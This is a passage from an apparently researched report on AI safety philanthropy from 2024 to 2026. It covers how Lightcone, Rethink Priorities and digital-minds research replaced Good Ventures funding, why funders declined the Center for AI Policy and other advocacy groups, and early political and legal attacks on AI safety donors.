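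Habryka doubted that a new donor could get independent advice from Open Philanthropy, because staff would still worry about how the grants reflected on Moskovitz. He thought some employees should leave and set up a separate organization if somebody offered more than about $200 million. Moskovitz answered that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders, not from formal control. He said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. Another commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic, because many think tanks start with one funder and slowly develop a reputation of their own.

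More donors would also make it harder for any of them to protect the field's reputation. One reader pointed out that a new funder might care less than Good Ventures about how its grants affected everyone else. FTX, another large donor, had spent rapidly on projects that looked bad, which hurt EA and Open Philanthropy too. The reader wanted better publicity and more funders, but didn't expect the movement to get both. Moskovitz replied that spreading risky work among several donors mitigates some of the risks, "some of the time". Spreading the work can reduce the number of grants he personally has to defend, but it can't stop another donor from paying for a venue like Lighthaven, or a newspaper from calling it an EA venue after Good Ventures has stopped paying.

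## How organizations that lost Good Ventures money replaced it

When Good Ventures withdrew from several funding areas in June 2024, it hoped other donors would take over some of them. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue, has since relied on public appeals and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Rethink Priorities, which had used Good Ventures' money to study shrimp and insect welfare, found one large donor for part of that work within months.

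### Lightcone's grants before 2024

In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.5 million to Lightcone over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, although the wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check. The next grants, in October 2023, were the last. They totaled $2.96 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

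The exit grant shows that Open Philanthropy was already withdrawing from most of Lightcone's projects eight months before Good Ventures announced anything. It also fits Habryka's recollection that staff would fund only LessWrong. Lightcone's loss in 2024 was therefore the chance to renew the LessWrong money, worth about $1.3 million a year.

Lightcone's annual spending had also fallen by then, from $8 million to $3 million. FTX's failure explains much of this drop, and the end of Lighthaven's renovation may explain some of the rest. Individual donors kept Lightcone going in 2023. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

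### The first public appeal

In late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* asked readers for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. Habryka understood Good Ventures' new rule to exclude any project that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of its work and the case for the rest was strong. He found the exact boundaries unclear, but said Lightcone was "solidly out".

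Lightcone expected to spend $4.45 million in the coming year. The largest items were $1.6 million for Lighthaven's upkeep, $1.4 million for six core staff and $1 million in interest on Lighthaven's mortgage. Lightcone expected to earn $2.55 million, which left a gap of $1.9 million. It owed another $1 million in postponed interest.

SFF was the obvious donor to turn to, but it could not replace all the lost money. About half of its Recommenders usually recuse themselves from judging Lightcone because they are friends with the staff. Jaan Tallinn, Lightcone's main backer, and a related company had also provided $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, as an advance on future donations. To offset this advance, Tallinn now withholds half of every grant SFF recommends to Lightcone, until the total withheld reaches $1.29 million.

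Tallinn had provided the mortgage too, so some of the money Lightcone raises goes back to him as interest. He was now its most important remaining donor and its creditor on two debts, which made its replacement funding precarious. Habryka estimated very roughly that, compared with 2022, two-thirds of Lightcone's funding sources had disappeared and another sixth would go toward the advance.

The appeal raised a little over $2 million. In mid-2025, SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grant program for EA community projects, gave enough for Lightcone to make the postponed interest payment without borrowing again. Its deficit for the year was $3.1 million, made up of $400,000 for Lighthaven, $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, and the $1 million in late interest. Donations were almost exactly the same amount.

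### The second appeal

Lightcone Infrastructure had replaced the money for one year, but when it made its next appeal in December 2025, it had less than a month's spending in the bank. It again aimed for $3 million and said that $2 million would pay for business as usual. Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Donors of more than $20,000 could have a meeting room or gazebo named after them.

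SFF offered to add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million in donations. Lightcone had applied for 25 percent, but the advance halved the rate.

By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, just above the level at which Lightcone had expected to close. Lightcone probably raised more, because people could also give in other ways. It was still operating and starting new projects in November 2026.

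Individual donors had their own preferences. *my 2025 donations so far* describes a $100,000 gift to Lightcone, made largely out of respect for Habryka's judgment, which SFF then matched. A couple also gave $100,000, about twice their donation of the previous year. But someone who had given $100,000 a year earlier decided not to repeat the gift. The donor admired LessWrong but was unenthusiastic about Lightcone's conferences, its campaigns to influence the public and its work for Democrats.

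That work was a website for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to moderate its positions. The report's team paid Lightcone for the website, but they too worried about being associated with it, and then asked Lightcone to publish a disclaimer saying that hiring it did not imply support for its other activities or philosophical views.

Some small donors also came to object to what they had funded, much as Moskovitz had. A critic on the EA Forum reported that Habryka would be willing to rent Lighthaven to AI companies for recruiting, perhaps at a higher price. The critic added that some friends who had donated said they regretted it. An organization with many donors can survive losing a few, but it has to campaign for funds every year. The December 2025 appeal was almost 15,000 words long.

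Lightcone didn't noticeably reduce its main projects. Lighthaven had its busiest year so far in 2025, LessWrong's traffic grew, and the team built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. Lightcone cut back mainly on software and other services for donors, which it said it could not afford to develop. Staff salaries had also not risen for some time. Lightcone's policy was to pay employees about 70 percent of what they could earn in industry, but the actual percentage was gradually falling.

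The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another organization with deep roots in the rationality community, missed its $6 million fundraising target, but a donor gave $2.9 million in January 2026 to complete it. Shortly afterward, Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). So by 2026, ties to the rationality community did not by themselves prevent an organization from getting his money. MIRI doesn't run a venue or a large discussion site, which may have made it easier for him to support.

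### Whether Lightcone would have kept the money anyway

In its appeals, Lightcone emphasizes that its former funders still consider it cost-effective and avoid funding it for other reasons. The best evidence is a comment on the first appeal by Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone. He wrote that LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, had been "strongly positive" for AI safety, and that many readers could reasonably consider Lightcone among their best options for giving.

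But Rose also wrote that Good Ventures had exited before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, or how much to give. He wasn't sure what his team would have decided. He had no strong view on Lighthaven or the other projects, and he guessed that the returns on extra funding would diminish faster for LessWrong than for many other grantees, because users write most of the site's content.

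Open Philanthropy had twice surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, and asked what had helped them. About 200 people answered in 2020. Open Philanthropy's analysts weighted the answers by how valuable they expected each person's work to be, then divided each organization's costs by the points it received. LessWrong cost $46 per point and 80,000 Hours cost $88. About 350 people answered in 2023. Among their most important influences, they mentioned LessWrong and Lightcone's other work a combined 55 times, not counting the writings of LessWrong's founder, and 80,000 Hours, which had a much larger budget, 125 times.

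These are good results, but the method favors organizations like Lightcone. As Rose pointed out, Open Philanthropy chose respondents who had ended up in the field, so it heard little from anyone LessWrong had put off or harmed. The surveys also measure what past spending achieved, but a donor today needs to know what the next million dollars would do. One donor gave $3,000 partly out of gratitude, but thought money beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid large cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Another reader asked why a struggling nonprofit was paying its core staff an average of $230,000.

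The LessWrong grant would probably have continued in some form, but the public evidence doesn't show that it would have been as large. Open Philanthropy's staff had already declined to fund Lighthaven and the donor software.

### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its recent work, including its publications on shrimp and farmed insects. A few months after the withdrawal, the Navigation Fund, a foundation financed by Jed McCaleb, committed to supporting the insect work through 2026. Nobody had made a similar commitment for the group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals, so these were at risk.

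The commenter who described these losses was more worried about the long run than about the next year or two, and thought the areas' prospects had become much worse. Rethink Priorities had replaced one large donor with another, the Navigation Fund, whose commitment expires in December 2026. The insect researchers will then depend again on one foundation's decision.

Rethink Priorities also raised some money to replace its apparent losses in research on AI sentience, but got no long-term commitments.

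### Digital minds research

The wider field of digital minds research had less funding to replace, because Good Ventures had declined to enter it rather than withdrawn from a large program. Moskovitz wrote in June 2024 that, as he understood it, the field didn't yet need much money. He hoped for a donor who would also do the intellectual work and explain the subject to the public.

Several donors stepped in before October 2025, when Good Ventures partly reversed course. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund jointly offered fellowships and grants for work on digital sentience. AI companies also paid for some research. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of its own models and announced a research program on the subject in April 2025.

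The joint program is close to what Moskovitz had asked for, because several funders shared the cost and the responsibility. But it took about a year to appear, and an organization with salaries to pay can't always wait that long. Companies that sell AI systems also have a financial interest in what the researchers they fund conclude about those systems, so the field still needs funders without that interest.

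| Case | Money lost | Replacement donors | Time taken | What was dropped or left at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | About $1.3 million a year for LessWrong | Individuals, SFF, EA Infrastructure Fund | About a year to cover 2025, then a new appeal | Most work on software for donors |
| Rethink Priorities: insects | Part of the support for its invertebrate work | Navigation Fund, through 2026 | A few months | No known cuts |
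| Rethink Priorities: other invertebrates and wild animals | Support for much of this work | None secure by late 2024 | Unresolved at that point | Projects without secure funding |
| Digital minds | Mostly grants it might have received later | Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, Navigation Fund, Anthropic | About a year | Long-term plans at Rethink Priorities |

Most of the replacement money came from people already in the field. Tallinn and McCaleb funded much of what Good Ventures had dropped, and Buterin had helped Lightcone through 2023. This supports both Habryka's belief that strange work has its own patrons and Moskovitz's complaint that there were too few of them.

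### Why so few donors were ready

This was partly because each remaining funder had some reason not to help. The UK's research agency ARIA and the AI companies had started AI safety grant programs, but these fund research, not websites or venues. Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund because Habryka helped manage it, and for the same reason it did not apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund until 2025. Habryka doubted that the Infrastructure Fund would give again, because he expected its new leaders to be much more averse to being associated with Lightcone.

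Donors also have a reason to wait for one another. When one donor gives first, the nonprofit needs less from the others, who then have more money for the causes only they care about. When Good Ventures withdrew from an area, each remaining donor who liked the work could hope that someone else would pay for it.

Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how concentrated the field's funding had become. In the comments on the Good Ventures announcement, he wrote that he had spent years on projects meant to bring in more donors, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them.

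One of these projects was the S-Process, the software SFF uses to combine its Recommenders' judgments. Lightcone Infrastructure noted in an earlier appeal that it wrote the application. Funders distributed more than $100 million through the S-Process over five years. The other project was Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's own program for donors besides Tallinn.

The complaint surprised one reader because Tallinn already wanted to give away large sums, so it seemed natural for him to pay for the tools that helped him do it, and this kept him independent. The reader thought that if Open Philanthropy had funded these programs, they would have resembled regranting, in which a donor lets other people choose some of its grants. Regranting adds decision-makers but no new money, and the donor can end it at any time. An endowment that Open Philanthropy couldn't take back would have been different.

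Habryka replied that he had never asked for money to give away. He wanted Open Philanthropy to pay for building and running the software, which he hoped would attract new donors. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave this to Tallinn. He thought discouragement had done more damage than the refusals, but he had gathered this mostly from casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them, which others can't easily check.

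The reader was mostly right about SFF, which still distributes mainly Tallinn's money. The objection is weaker against Lightspeed, whose value depended on donors who had not yet appeared. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software cost $1 million and had a 5 percent chance of persuading someone to give $30 million. The expected gain would be $1.5 million, so paying for it would be a reasonable bet. At a 1 percent chance, the expected gain would be only $300,000. Nobody in the discussion gave an estimate, and Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had turned him down before asking what the work would cost.

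He has no clear example of success either. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, used the S-Process for its own grants, but it was already giving money away. Its example doesn't show that good software leads people to start giving, though it can help them give well. Even long personal conversations had rarely persuaded rich people to give much, so an easier way to choose grants might not have changed many minds.

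Moskovitz told Habryka he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have actively dissuaded him from looking for other funders, and agreed that having Good Ventures as the sole funder had itself made it harder to find others. He wrote that the field had recently "lost valuable time and energy" as a result, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". He expected Habryka and Open Philanthropy's staff to spend more time looking for donors, which he thought would be very good for these causes in the long run.

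He apologized for the lost time, but it's still unclear whether Lightspeed would have worked. FTX's rise had also made the search for donors seem less urgent. Another commenter said it had been a mistake to treat FTX and Open Philanthropy as enough variety among funders, but admitted that people can only do so many things at once. Even if Open Philanthropy had funded Lightspeed in 2023, it would have had only about a year to find donors before Good Ventures withdrew.

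### A second attempt at a shared platform

Lightcone returned to the idea in 2026 with Lightcone Commons, a website where several funders can read the same applications and choose evaluators whose advice they want to follow. Funders don't have to commit money in advance. On the site, Lightcone complains that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees" because they care more about good publicity than results. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants for its first round.

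The platform tries to solve the waiting problem by having funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Neither funder then gains by waiting for the other to pay the full cost. If one is giving $9 million in total, another is giving $1 million, and both want to support a project that needs $100,000, the first pays $90,000 and the second pays $10,000.

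Ought sponsors a fund whose applicants also enter the platform's main round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Ought is a nonprofit that once received one of the FTX Future Fund's largest AI grants. Its sponsorship is a sign of interest from beyond Tallinn's circle, but it doesn't resolve the reader's objection about new money because Ought was already in the field.

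Lightcone hopes for much larger donors. In the December 2025 appeal, Habryka wrote that it would not surprise him if Anthropic's employees were trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, although he expected only about half of such money to be given out. He admitted that Lightcone was an awkward choice to help them because its relationship with AI companies is fairly adversarial, but he didn't see anyone else doing the job well.

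The platform could also help fund Lightcone itself. Funders pay a 5 percent fee, of which evaluators get 2 points and Lightcone gets 3. For Lightcone's share to match its last LessWrong grant, the platform would have to distribute about $43 million a year, compared with about $35 million in SFF's entire 2025 round.

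## Advocacy groups and cautious donors, 2024 to 2026

Advocacy groups lobby, campaign and protest, so they attract more publicity than researchers do. A donor worried about reputation would have good reason to avoid them. The best-documented case is the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington that ran out of money in 2025. Its director then published the rejections he had received from funders.

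### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. In its launch statement, CAIP said it would turn policy ideas into draft laws and lobby for them immediately, while many other groups were building influence to use later. It also planned to tell politicians openly that it was worried about human extinction.

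CAIP's model bill would make developers of the most advanced AI systems hire private auditors. A small new government office could block a system's release if the audit looked inadequate. CAIP didn't ask for a ban or pause on building superintelligence, because congressional staff responded to that idea with blank stares and ended the meeting.

In May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), appealed for donations on the EA Forum. CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, almost all of it for the salaries and health insurance of ten people. By comparison, Meta alone had spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024. CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

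CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, but its funding fell by more than half in 2025. Green-Lowe listed eight funders he had approached without success: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, the crowdfunding site Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. He said they gave him no specific criticisms. By his account, some had better opportunities, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

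The list may be slightly too long, since someone from Manifund replied that Manifund had not spoken with CAIP before. They also offered to pass on at least $50,000 if CAIP could raise that much on the site. But the appeal didn't bring in enough, and by June 2025 CAIP had stopped operating because it could not pay its staff.

### The reasons funders gave

Open Philanthropy sent the most detailed rejection email. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and judged its lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. It also set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organizations, for which "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donor dollars scarce".

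Under the US tax code, donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), but the charity can do only limited lobbying and can't endorse candidates. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely and endorse candidates, but gifts to it aren't deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to one. CAIP had endorsed two candidates for Congress. It thought that about 40 percent of its work would qualify as charitable, and it was setting up a sister charity to do that part, but the tax authorities hadn't yet approved it.

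The phrase "heightened sensitivities" is the closest any of these funders came to mentioning reputation. It could mean bad press, angry politicians or the legal care that lobbying money requires, and it referred to 501(c)(4) groups in general. Open Philanthropy may have set a higher bar for lobbyists partly for reputational reasons, but its stated reasons for placing CAIP below that bar concerned CAIP's abilities and results.

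The other funders said less. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that its donors couldn't afford to fund every AI policy opportunity that was more promising. Macroscopic Ventures said only that it had consulted some advisers and decided against a grant. SFF, which had supported CAIP earlier, forwarded anonymous comments from its evaluators. One said there wasn't enough money to fund all the policy groups they had found that were better than CAIP. Another, who was "not a DC insider", had mainly deferred to people in Washington.

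| Funder | Doubts about effectiveness | Tax or lobbying limits | Reputation | Fear of partisanship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as "heightened sensitivities" | Not mentioned |
| Longview Philanthropy | Yes, compared with other groups | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| SFF evaluators | Yes, compared with other groups | SFF was limiting grants to 501(c)(4) groups | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
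| Long-Term Future Fund | Yes, from individual managers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No reason given | No reason given | No reason given | No reason given |

The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter in March 2024, but two of its managers later talked to Green-Lowe. One, who had worked at CAIP himself, thought political advocacy was generally unpromising and that CAIP wasn't getting the results he wanted. The other worried that CAIP confused the danger of unreliable AI with the danger of human extinction from AI, and that it would give up honesty to gain influence. He wanted CAIP to be blunter about extinction, which is probably the opposite of what a donor trying to protect its image would have asked for.

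### Other explanations for CAIP's failure

Thomas Larsen, CAIP's co-founder and first chief executive, had also left in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to spend his time on research and forecasting. One reader guessed that donors had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest when he left. Green-Lowe agreed that donors had given his departure far too much weight.

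A former employee later gave a less flattering account. He said that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that its staff disagreed about strategy. People who knew the funders told him that these problems mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy, and he came to give them more weight. He still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high.

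Readers of the appeal suggested two other motives. One, who worked in government relations, said that Politico and others had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors by tying advocacy groups to their funders, but didn't know whether this had affected CAIP. Another pointed out that many large funders had invested in AI companies or were close to people who had, and so might not want to slow the companies down. This reader wasn't confident either, and noted that Jaan Tallinn funded CAIP despite having invested early in Anthropic. There is no direct evidence for either motive in CAIP's case.

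The funders' silence made it harder for CAIP to find other donors. One reader warned that when every major funder has passed on a well-known group, there is usually a reason, and the funders have little incentive to make it public. If foundations had merely found lobbying awkward, he would have expected some of them to say so and refer other donors to CAIP. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy had done something similar for Lightcone by publicly praising LessWrong, but nobody did it for CAIP. One small donor gave $10,000 after sleeping on the decision, while another didn't want to give unless enough others did to keep CAIP running.

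### Whether funders were biased toward research

Green-Lowe thought the deeper problem was who worked for the funders. In the sixth post of his series, he used public biographies and LinkedIn profiles to classify the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He concluded that there were almost four academic-style researchers for every expert in political advocacy.

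He found one person who definitely had several years' experience in politics or government, including some persuading. He counted each of five close calls as half an advocate and half a researcher. Ten people had minor political experience, such as internships, and he counted each as 15 percent of an advocate. The total was 5 advocates (1 + 2.5 + 1.5). Fifteen others were mainly researchers. Adding half of each close call and half of three people with minor political experience brought the total to 19 researchers (15 + 2.5 + 1.5), or 3.8 for every advocate.

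The ratio depends heavily on the five close calls. If all five were advocates, researchers would outnumber advocates 16.5 to 7.5, or about two to one. If all five were researchers, the ratio would be nearly nine to one. His category of researchers also included some recent graduates, because he reasoned that university had shaped how they think. But researchers outnumber advocates either way. One clear expert is also very few for five organizations that were judging lobbyists.

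It is less clear that this staffing caused the refusals. Green-Lowe had also estimated that the wider field of US AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6, and he thought grantmakers were funding people like themselves. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs; including them lowers the ratio to about 3.1. The field's resemblance to the grantmakers' own staffing is suggestive, but tax rules would also push money toward research, whatever the grantmakers' backgrounds. Open Philanthropy could also be just as unforthcoming with researchers. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, complained of limited engagement and shallow reviews.

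Funders seem to have accepted part of Green-Lowe's criticism before he published it. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it finally rejected CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June. Green-Lowe called this too little and too late. Funders also consulted people in Washington, though he thought many of them were too junior.

By 2026, the staff shortage was much broader. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, one grantmaker's blind spot about politics could affect almost 20 times CAIP's annual budget.

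### Whether scoring rubrics would have helped

In his last post, Green-Lowe complained that AI safety funders judged proposals without written scoring rubrics. He had helped run the grant competitions that federal law required for homelessness services. A program might earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing the apartments it had promised. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the organizers published the final scores. CAIP never learned how many meetings, press mentions or edited bills its donors expected. He thought that if he had known this in 2023, he might have changed CAIP's work or declined to take it on.

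He was right that none of the five appeared to use a detailed rubric of this kind, but they had some written standards. Open Philanthropy published six criteria for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, and said it weighed them "holistically". Longview published a list of questions and made numerical predictions about the grants it recommended. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored proposals from −5 to +5 and funded those averaging above 2.9, without assigning points to particular qualities.

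Green-Lowe sent the five funders drafts of his last two posts a week before publishing them. Several people corrected factual errors, but he said nobody answered his main objections, though some individuals defended their methods. One feared that a group paid by the meeting would schedule hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that a rubric could also score the quality of meetings, and that grantmakers could override the total score if they explained why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. He doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe had several counterexamples from mainstream foundations.

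The manager who had worked at CAIP had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment. One major donor said it tried to estimate how much good a group's favored laws would do and how close they had come to passing, which is hard to do for a group like CAIP. Suppose a strict law would do 100 units of good and has a 1 percent chance of passing, while a mild one would do 5 units and has a 20 percent chance. Their expected value is the same. If the strict law's chance is really 0.1 percent, it is worth only a tenth as much as the mild one. Nobody can reliably tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent, so a rubric would not settle a disagreement about which law is worth more.

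A published warning that Open Philanthropy held 501(c)(4) groups to a much higher standard, whatever the reason, would still have been useful to Green-Lowe before he hired ten people, because it could have shown him CAIP's standing with the funder.

### PauseAI US and MIRI

If donors were mainly avoiding controversy, groups more confrontational than CAIP should have done worse. One such group, PauseAI US, organizes protests and lobbies for an international treaty to stop development of the most advanced AI. In a comment on *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, a 2024 appeal to EA Forum readers, the group said that it had no big funders and that Open Philanthropy "will not fund us for political reasons".

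"Political reasons" might mean reputation, partisanship, the legal limits on lobbying or disagreement with a pause. Holly Elmore, who runs the group, wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring pause advocacy, and that its real motive was to serve Anthropic's interests. Open Philanthropy's leaders did have personal ties to Anthropic, but she offered no direct evidence that these decided the matter. Open Philanthropy may have thought a pause was bad policy or unachievable.

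PauseAI US withdrew $100,000 from its Manifund account in late 2024 and early 2025, $90,000 of which came from a single donor. The group had expected more from SFF, which had given it several smaller grants but nothing in that year's main round. Elmore later said the group had many funders, including SFF and the Future of Life Institute, and was probably healthier for not depending on Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures was apparently never a realistic source of funding, because the foundation's adviser had rejected PauseAI US's whole approach from the start.

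MIRI's message is more alarming than CAIP's. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. SFF still offered MIRI about $1.6 million in 2025, and Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026. He was therefore willing at least once to fund a group with a frightening message, though MIRI is much older and better known than CAIP, and is not mainly a lobbying group. His gift also came after CAIP had closed, so it doesn't show what he would have done a year earlier.

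Other evidence also points against a blanket ban on advocacy. Good Ventures made a significant contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI, though this was the only such grant CAIP's former employee could find on Open Philanthropy's public list. The group focused more on moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary standards, so the grant is consistent with a preference for milder lobbying. Michael Dickens, a donor who reviewed the field in *Where I am donating in 2024*, noted that Open Philanthropy had also recommended a grant to Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behavior by AI systems, and he saw no explicit blacklist of strategies. He reported this although he put an 80 percent chance on Open Philanthropy having bad judgment about AI policy and, as a rule of thumb, avoided funding anything it had funded.

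The former CAIP employee estimated that only about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 percent, went to direct lobbying. The figure is very uncertain because funders don't disclose all their political grants. He was 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent.

### Loud and quiet work

Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team, wrote in a later post that those who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should argue this "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. He had himself believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he became more agnostic when he took other people's opinions into account. He thought he differed from Yudkowsky much more in how confident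 he believed anyone could be about a technology nobody yet understood than in what he was willing to say in polite company.

But he credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips, AI companies' safety policies and the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI. He wrote that public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

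A funder that believes this will give more to quiet policy experts than to protesters, even if it doesn't care about its reputation. Still, quiet groups had received most of the money, so we would expect them to have achieved more. Green-Lowe thought the field had missed a chance in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI but nobody had a bill ready or a network of lobbyists to support one.

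Muehlhauser also shared a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticized leading AI companies, because some readers doubted that this was common. After a reader questioned one entry, he said the list mistakenly included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. The rest of the list is good evidence that criticizing an AI company didn't disqualify a grantee, but it doesn't show that Good Ventures would pay for a group whose main purpose was to campaign against those companies. Habryka suspected that criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures was riskier and could easily affect whether a recommended grant went through.

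### Whether donors should fear partisan groups

Some of the donors' caution was about harm to AI safety more than harm to their own reputations. The former CAIP employee reported that funders worried advocacy would lock in bad laws or make AI safety a partisan issue. He shared these worries, and said CAIP had tried to limit polarization by building relationships with both Republican and Democratic offices. But he expected AI to become a political issue anyway, and thought careful advocates might make it less divisive.

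The journalist Garrison Lovely, posting as garrison (2026), went further in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*. He argued on November 30, 2026, that partisan support for a popular policy makes the partisans look better without making the policy look worse. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed. Under intense partisan criticism, Trump gave way on tariffs and on what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis, because those policies were unpopular. Lovely wanted donors to fund groups on both the left and the right. He didn't expect many groups to refuse money from a donor who also funded the other side, since corporations routinely give to both parties.

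Garrison's examples mostly show that politicians will drop an unpopular policy when their opponents attack it. AI safety groups often need a majority to pass a new law, which is harder. Even a popular measure can fail when one party's politicians have reasons to resist it. Polls have long found that large majorities of Americans, including most Republicans, want background checks on all gun sales, but a bill to expand them failed in the Senate in 2013 after most Republican senators opposed it. Garrison himself expected it to be exceedingly difficult to persuade Trump to do anything that Trump thought would hurt the stock market.

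The argument also depends on AI safety being as prominent and popular as it was in late 2026. It doesn't show that donors were wrong in 2024, when far fewer voters were thinking about the subject and a first impression might have lasted.

In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht wrote that only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington could use the donations he expected from newly rich employees of AI companies. He warned that if donors gave those few too much money, the groups could overreach and provoke a forceful backlash. Funding groups with different politics and tactics, as Lovely suggests, would reduce this danger, but those groups would have to be founded first.

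Lovely made one exception to his claim about refusing money, for a donor as famous for partisanship as George Soros or Charles Koch. Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats and was already anxious about political retribution in 2024. After the attacks on AI safety donors in September 2026, a conservative group might well hesitate to take his money. Lovely's advice therefore suits a little-known donor better than Good Ventures. Even if partisan grants would help the cause, Moskovitz and Tuna would still face the political attacks for making them.

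## Political attacks on AI safety donors, 2025 to 2026

In 2023, reporters asked whether Open Philanthropy's money gave it too much influence in Washington. From 2025, AI companies, their investors and the Trump administration made a similar charge, much more aggressively, against the whole AI safety movement. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were the most frequent targets, but many of the attacks also involved the movement's donors.

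### Subpoenas, campaign money and a slogan

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode. Encode lobbies for AI safety laws and had opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least half a dozen such critics that year as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing the company. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether Musk was involved. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. Both men denied that Musk was behind their work.

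A small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer one of these subpoenas. Its funders may also find their names and emails in a court case they have nothing to do with, although the subpoenas contained no accusation of wrongdoing against any donor. A donor could avoid this exposure by not funding critics of OpenAI.

The industry also began spending on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the super PAC had more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

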